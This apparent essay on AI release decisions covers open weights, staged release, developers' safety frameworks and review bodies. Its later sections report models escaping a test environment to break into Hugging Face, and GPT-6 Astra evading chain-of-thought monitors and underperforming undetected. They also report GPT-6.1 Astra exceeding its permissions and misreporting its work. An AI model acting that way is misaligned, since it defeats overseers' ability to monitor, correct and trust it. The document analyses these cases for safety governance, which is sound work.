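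A developer therefore needs to compare the model both with what is already available and with what was available at a fixed date. The first comparison shows the effect of this release, and the second shows whether the total harm has become intolerable. If it has, the developer may not be able to solve the problem alone, but it should at least not call the situation safe.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

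A release can reduce harm as well as add it, because defenders can also use the model or the research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Publication adds little to the abilities of attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or who cannot use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mainly helps groups that are already very capable, while code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. The two Brown students who copied GPT-2 needed only OpenAI's published method and free computing. A spammer with no training in machine learning would have needed the weights and probably a simple interface.

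Defenders also gain little from knowledge they already have. New knowledge helps them only if an effective defence exists and they can afford to put it in place everywhere it is needed. Publication can help by warning people about a danger and drawing more researchers to the problem, but the warning is redundant if the misuse is obvious.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This test is stricter than a post-AI baseline, and it prevents developers from each excusing their own release by pointing to the others.

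Much of the debate over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice works because of particular features of software. Programmers can often correct the code within weeks, the correction removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users less.

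AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which software updates cannot remove. In 2019 criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They succeeded because people have the useful habit of recognising one another by voice. Telling the public to trust nothing they hear would burden them and might make them doubt true information.

Automatic detection also has drawbacks. A system that detects cloned voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector. The developers of the text generator Grover found that when they used a detector to filter its articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Large technology companies would often have to build the defences, but they may gain less from publication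 than a small group of criminals would, because they employ many AI researchers who could have made the discovery themselves.

From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with argument and selected examples but do not measure the fraction. The 2024 elections are a partial counterexample, since researchers found little damage from AI fakes even though there was no technical fix for voters' credulity. The comparison with computer security also works much better when the misuse is an attack on software, because defenders can use the same AI to find and patch flaws. They can do this more safely if they get the model before the public does, an arrangement researchers have also studied with game theory.

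### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out most of the benefits of openness, which go well beyond security. Outside scrutiny is one of the most important. If anyone can download a model, auditors and journalists can test it without the developer's permission and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers often employ few people from the marginalised groups their products may harm. They also note that outsiders have repeatedly found problems in digital technology that its makers missed.

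Researchers also need the weights for some work, including much of the research into how models operate internally. If a company offers a model only through its own service and later retires it, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Safety filters can also hinder research. Some social scientists simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would refuse to produce.

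Open weights also let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone for all its users, who may live under different laws and hold different values. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to process patient records, and a small company can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect.

Release can also save others money. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices, more than most small firms or university groups can spend. Once Meta released the weights, they could build on the models without paying to train them. Having a variety of customised models may also be safer than having every product depend on one, because a flaw in a shared model can cause failures everywhere at once.

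Some benefits of release are as hard to foresee as the harms. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists fostering unexpected uses among the reasons for openness. An assessment team that counts dozens of possible misuses but only the planned beneficial uses will overestimate the net harm.

Openness does not provide all these benefits automatically. Outsiders often cannot find out where a bias came from without the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Free weights help smaller firms compete in applications, but they do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that lead in chips and computing.

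In July 2026 the argument became a public dispute. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just nearly matched the performance of the leading American models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government to avoid premature restrictions. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and Amazon. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) notes that OpenAI also signed, but later than the first signatories.

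The letter concedes that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main safety argument is that closed models also carry risks. Someone can steal or misuse them, they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if the whole economy relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses.

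Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

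Both sides have money at stake. Closed developers benefit from restrictions on free competitors, and several signatories sell the chips and computing power that people need to run open models. The letter supports its security claims mostly by analogy with open-source software. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies, since the analogy is fairly convincing for cyberattacks but much weaker for biology or fraud. The letter's arguments about competition and customers' control do not depend on the analogy, and Amodei accepted many of them.

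### The case against a release that nobody can undo

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. Tse and colleagues are a useful source on the risks because Z.AI releases its own models with open weights. Secrecy can also have lasting effects if, as Whittlestone and Ovadya warn, it concentrates control of AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. But governments can at least regulate a company or order it to share access.

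After an open release, the developer no longer controls access to the model, so the only safeguards left are those built into it, and these are fragile. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but researchers have defeated some of the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users who fine-tune a model on harmless data can also accidentally weaken its safety training.

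If one expert team removes an open model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including criminals who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, and to set lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to be one of the more durable protections, because users cannot easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. But they can supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

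These arguments are strongest for deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes broad social harms worse than closed release does. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, became widespread among users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. But OpenAI could change ChatGPT after learning of the problem, whereas nobody can change every copy of an open model.

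### What waiting is worth

A developer unsure about a harm can release the model to a small group first and see what happens. The value of this first stage depends on the chance that it reveals the harm. Suppose a full release has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 10 units and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 70. Its expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2. If the only alternative is to withhold the model forever, which has a value of 0, the developer should release it.

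Now suppose the developer can begin with a small stage. If the model is harmful, this stage always reveals the problem after a loss of 7, and the developer stops. If the model is safe, the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 7 = 7.4, nearly four times that of releasing everything at once.

But if the small stage reveals the harm only 30% of the time, the developer goes on to a full release in the other 70% of harmful cases and incurs the full loss of 70. The average loss when the model is harmful is then 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 70 = 51.1, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 51.1, or about 3, only one unit more than an immediate full release. If the chance of detection falls below about 14%, staging is worse than releasing everything at once, because the benefit lost to delay exceeds the expected harm avoided.

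The results also depend heavily on the estimated probability of harm:

| Plan | Value if the chance of harm is 10% | Value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Full release at once | 2 | −6 |
| Small stage that always reveals the harm | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Small stage that reveals it 30% of the time | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Small stage that never reveals it | 1.1 | −6.8 |

Few forecasters could reliably tell a 10% chance of social harm from a 20% chance, yet full release is worthwhile at 10% and not at 20%. A small first stage of release is worthwhile at either probability if it always reveals the harm, but if it usually misses the harm, release is still not worthwhile at 20%.

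Staging therefore helps little against harms that appear only at scale, such as a general loss of trust in recordings. Keeping the full release reversible may be more valuable for these harms. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the first stage would reveal the harm 30% of the time. If the developer can still withdraw the product after full release, losing 30 instead of 70, the plan is worth about 5.8. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this protection, and even a hosted service provides it only if someone notices the harm in time and the company is willing to act.

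Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies, and they disagree about how society learns whether a technology is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not easily stop using it. They assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however much they use the technology. Under this assumption, it is best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

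Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He assumes that people discover harms mainly by using the technology, so they would learn little by waiting and would find problems sooner if they adopted it faster. His argument is stronger when people can reverse adoption, so it supports wide release through a hosted service better than it supports publishing the weights.

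In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assume that developers can test for harm to others before full release, at some cost. They find that neither compulsory testing nor a regulator's approval is enough on its own. If tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with legal liability for the harm comes close to the best outcome for society, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage. This result depends on tests that can detect the harm, and it is doubtful that tests can detect slow social effects.

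The right assumption probably varies with the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangerous abilities, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. Emotional dependence became measurable only once very many people were using chatbots, which fits Gans's model. Simply waiting can also help, for example if outside researchers develop better tests while a model stays private.

A developer often does not know which kind of harm it faces. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for rules that work tolerably well however learning happens. In their model, a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by combining a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experimentation. A developer could apply such a limit by capping the number of users until it has evidence about the harms it most fears. The cap limits the damage even if the developer is wrong about how those harms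 would come to light.

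## Setting tests and thresholds that can stop a release

Since 2023, some AI developers have tried to settle part of the release decision before a model is finished. They publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or no release. A company can make these promises more calmly when it has no launch date to meet.

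In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's thresholds helped delay a major release. In September, the company withheld another model because of behaviour that none of its thresholds covered.

### How the procedure works

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a good example of the procedure.

The company begins by choosing which dangers to track, using five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, in the sense that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021. Finally, people must feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it. OpenAI decided that three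 areas met the criteria, and it set two thresholds for each:

| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological weapon without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
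| AI self-improvement | Equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, testers can't tell whether it could have. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a way to get better performance.

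The company starts with automated tests and chooses in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order a slower study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

Developers also test the safeguards. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. They might look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

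The developer then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument for this, backed by evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that developers typically use: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Inability is probably the easiest to test, but a developer can no longer use this argument once its models become capable enough.

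OpenAI's equivalent is a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. An internal safety group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires them during development, because such a model could do serious damage from inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

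OpenAI also allows itself an exception: it may reduce its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a broader commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to handle them safely. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. It argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. It now publishes regular risk reports in which it argues for an overall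 judgement of how dangerous its models are.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, much as OpenAI's does. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that causes severe harm. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before publicly releasing any model that has reached a relevant level.

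OpenAI therefore had the most explicit rule for stopping work when it needed one in August 2026.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 6 OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent carrying out tasks with tools. It voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

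OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was over the threshold. This was sensible, since a company that waits for proof may spend weeks developing a dangerous model under weak safeguards.

OpenAI already had another reason to slow down. In July, some of its other models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing a task well) on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

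Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to this pause. Fortune pointed out that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause, but OpenAI later described the two weeks as a response to the break-in. Smaller training runs and tests continued, so the pause fell short of the complete halt that the framework prescribed for a Critical model. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical.

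OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Before the break-in, the company had not monitored all training in which models used tools.

OpenAI also began rewriting the framework. It had said in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when such models were still hypothetical.

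On September 1 OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

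Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack took control of the computer when someone opened a single web file. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results met it.

An inability argument was now out of the question, and OpenAI relied on control and alignment. Its main test results were:

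| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | Never |

About one in twelve jailbreak attempts still got past Astra's refusals, so the company added other safeguards. It used automated classifiers to detect misuse, applied stricter refusals to accounts that seemed risky, and at first let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. The break-in test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with the cyber safeguards turned off.

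In one document, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the company set the standard first or fitted it to the safeguards it had. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, acknowledges a weakness in the case. Much of the monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

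These results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to hide what it was doing, but they still weaken the control argument and make the good alignment scores harder to trust. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts that Astra was much safer than Sol for everyday work. It argues that we can't be confident in the comparison beyond that, because Astra often recognised when it was being tested.

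### Why OpenAI withheld one model and released the next

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

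*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain gave two reasons. The model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its permissions and on a test of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both results could be side effects of persistence. A model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will sometimes find an unauthorised way around it, and may leave this out of its report.

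The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra was based on its propensities, meaning what it tended to do, rather than on a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra had already crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it. The framework allows for such a decision because a developer can use evidence of good behaviour in a Safeguards Report, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. Soon after the 2025 revision, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the sections on safeguards because they generally did not specify how much assurance safeguards had to provide, and so committed OpenAI to little.

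OpenAI gave up a lot by cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision is some of the best evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, even though OpenAI's published rules did not clearly require the company to cancel.

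OpenAI published the safety report for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to the report's main findings, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was again Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires only security controls at that threshold.

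OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6.2 Astra mainly by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed similarly on most alignment tests, especially those involving work as an agent, and OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly corrected by making it refuse more high-risk requests.

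GPT-6.2 Astra therefore had a milder form of a problem for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, or at least a related one. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. Omitting an obstacle from a report may be less serious than concealing an unauthorised action, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on agent work, which suggests that it kept within its permissions about as well. But OpenAI published no limit for either behaviour, so nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard to both models.

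Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6 Astra was quite badly aligned, which would make it a poor standard for judging its successors. He also expected alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score from a newer model would mean that its alignment had got worse. If he is right, comparing each model with the last has the same weakness as using a moving baseline to estimate marginal risk.

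### Anthropic's case for carrying on

Anthropic reached a different conclusion than OpenAI. On August 14 it released a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection.

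Anthropic justified not pausing with a control argument, claiming that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might otherwise require a pause. The argument holds only if staff follow the safeguards and the safeguards work, and Anthropic would have to show both again for each more capable model. Such an argument can weaken as models improve. For example, OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors better than Sol.

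The two companies acted more alike than their announcements suggested. Neither stopped developing models, and both were preparing to list on the stock market, which may have given them a financial reason to judge their own safeguards sufficient. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

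### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
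|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the work that proposed it, so the study does not check the standard independently. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They graded whether the document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, went beyond anything a reader could have predicted from the company's framework. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions.

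Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Without this figure, a threshold has no clear justification, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that promised to keep risk "acceptable" has done so.

Many commitments were also optional. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would take steps "as appropriate", often without specifying who would make the final decision. Some, such as OpenAI for Critical models, promised to develop safeguards later instead of describing them in advance. Stelling and colleagues concede that this flexibility may be practical while the science is immature. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

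Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the most important result for unforeseen harm. They tested for a fixed list of dangers, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. A developer could follow such a framework perfectly and still miss a danger that was not on its list when testing began.

### Harms that have no threshold

These lists mostly omit diffuse social harms. OpenAI's closest category was persuasion, which its first framework tracked. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could produce content capable of convincing almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in its April 2025 revision.

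The company gave three reasons. It already prohibited using its products for political manipulation and investigated violations. It thought many problems of AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for tracing where content came from. It also judged that the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It continued to study persuasion and users' emotional well-being outside the framework.

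Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with the milder forms of persuasion, but argued that no social response could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone of anything, and that a framework exists to track such dangers long before they arrive. His objection is strong because OpenAI could have put persuasion in the research categories it introduced in the same revision, which covered dangers that it could not yet measure well or that did not meet all its criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons there but left persuasion out.

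The evidence on persuasion partly supports both sides. In the chatbot experiments with American voters, the effect was far below OpenAI's old Critical threshold, but small changes can matter in a close election if enough people talk to the chatbot.

OpenAI's policies now cover harmful manipulation again. In May, the company announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework that includes it, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind had already added a threshold for manipulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which argued for a fixed baseline, goes further and recommends that developers and governments also set limits for discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

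Thresholds for manipulation still leave out many of the harms that have surprised developers. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, meets some of OpenAI's five criteria. It is plausible, largely new since 2021, and measurable, though mainly after release. But it develops slowly and in most cases involves neither death nor grave injury, so it would probably fail the criteria on severity and immediacy even if it affected millions of people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with simulated conversations about mental health, but these are separate from the assessment against the thresholds, so a bad result would not trigger any of the commitments in the framework.

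A general loss of trust in recordings might count as irreparable, since people would already have changed their habits by the time anyone could measure the damage. But a developer would have to predict that loss before release, when it has little evidence. The criteria therefore favour sudden disasters with an identifiable cause, for which tests are easier to design.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list short. If nobody can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can use that threshold to justify stopping any release or none. Developers are also poorly placed to decide how much persuasion or economic change a society should accept. But some social thresholds would be practical. A developer could repeat the voter experiment before each release and promise to withhold any model that shifted participants' views by more than a set number of points. The voice-cloning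 company could promise not to admit more customers if it found fraud in more than one recording per 100,000.

The developer can test for the limit on persuasion in advance because it concerns what a model can do, but the limit on fraud concerns what customers have done, so it can only stop the next stage of a release. Many diffuse harms need a limit on use, because they do not depend on a model being especially capable. For example, a test of how well a model writes would not have revealed when people would start flooding websites with low-grade articles.

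## Deciding who reviews a release and who can refuse it

OpenAI's published rules did not clearly require it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so the outcome depended on who judged the test results and who had the authority to act on them. Reviewers matter even more when a harm has no threshold, because someone has to notice the problem, convince others that it is serious, and get the release changed or stopped. Several kinds of body review releases, but few can refuse one.

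### Six kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | What it sees | When it acts | Can it refuse? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Everything about its own project | From the first idea | Only by declining to continue | Its managers |
| Internal safety committee | Test results and planned safeguards | Mostly shortly before release | Usually not; it makes recommendations | The chief executive |
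| Ethics board | Whatever the company shows it | Depends on its charter | Only if the company has made its decisions binding | Management or the directors, unless its decisions bind them |
| Company board | Mostly what management reports | When it chooses to review a decision | Yes | Shareholders, by replacing directors |
| Conference or journal | The finished paper | After most of the research is complete | Yes, but only for its own pages | Nobody, but the researchers can publish elsewhere |
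| Outside assessor | Whatever its agreement with the company allows | Usually late, sometimes during development | Usually not; it can warn or publish | The company |

The people who can stop a system's release often know less about it than others who have little say in the decision. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many company directors work part-time and rely on information from management. An ethics board could give directors a second source of advice. It could also review individual releases, check the company's risk assessments, and give employees a trusted place to report misconduct.

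A company can make an ethics board's decisions binding, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But an ethics board usually cannot force the company's directors to do anything. Other teams may even assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the ethics board to catch mistakes.

Two advisory boards failed publicly. Google closed its external advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests about some of the members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Advisory board members can embarrass a company by resigning, but they also give up whatever influence they had. In a more successful case cited by Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role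 in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific than most about who decides. In May 2026 OpenAI said it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The 2025 version sets out five steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can order a deeper study if it is unsure.
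3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of the company's board can review the decision and demand further information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

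The advisory group has little independent power. Company leaders appoint its members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms that the leaders can renew. The leaders can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding advice. A member who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to persuade the chief executive or hope that the directors take up the case. The directors can review any release, but the framework does not require them to approve each one.

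As further checks, any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

The whole review depends on the staff who do the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. If the testing did get weaker, the advisory group and the directors might not find out, because both rely largely on what staff and management tell them.

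Other industries sometimes give each reviewer a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) uses the example of a rocket launch, in which the launch team asks every station whether it is ready and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can release a model over the advisory group's objections unless the board intervenes.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

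OpenAI's procedure mostly concerns models that are finished or nearly so. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) proposed a review that would start much earlier and involve the whole field. It drew on two years of meetings held after the release of GPT-2, and it made two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including the purpose of the work, its likely consequences and how much computing it used. The computing figure helps readers judge who could copy the work.
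- Researchers should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work, for example by holding seminars on it.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier, including when a team is first forming its ideas.
- Leaders should also praise people who point out harms, so that nobody fears losing funding or a publication for doing so.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously a paper's authors have considered its consequences.
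- They should also set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to decide what to do about papers that pose a serious risk. These experts could suggest removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

The last two recommendations separate the quality of the authors' thinking from the danger of their work. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks the authors listed, authors would soon learn to list only mild ones.

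Partnership on AI also described how its own proposals could go wrong. They would take time from researchers and already overworked reviewers. Slow or superficial procedures could make researchers resent the effort. Authors might hide serious risks or play down the importance of their work, and an honest list of misuses might give criminals ideas. Researchers might avoid basic science that has no obvious benefit. Reviewers with different values or from different cultures might disagree about what counts as harm.

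The risk most relevant to unforeseen harm is a false sense of security. A team that has passed a review may think it has dealt with every danger and stop looking, although even careful reviewers will miss some. Partnership on AI therefore wanted researchers to keep reconsidering the consequences as a project develops, rather than assess them only once.

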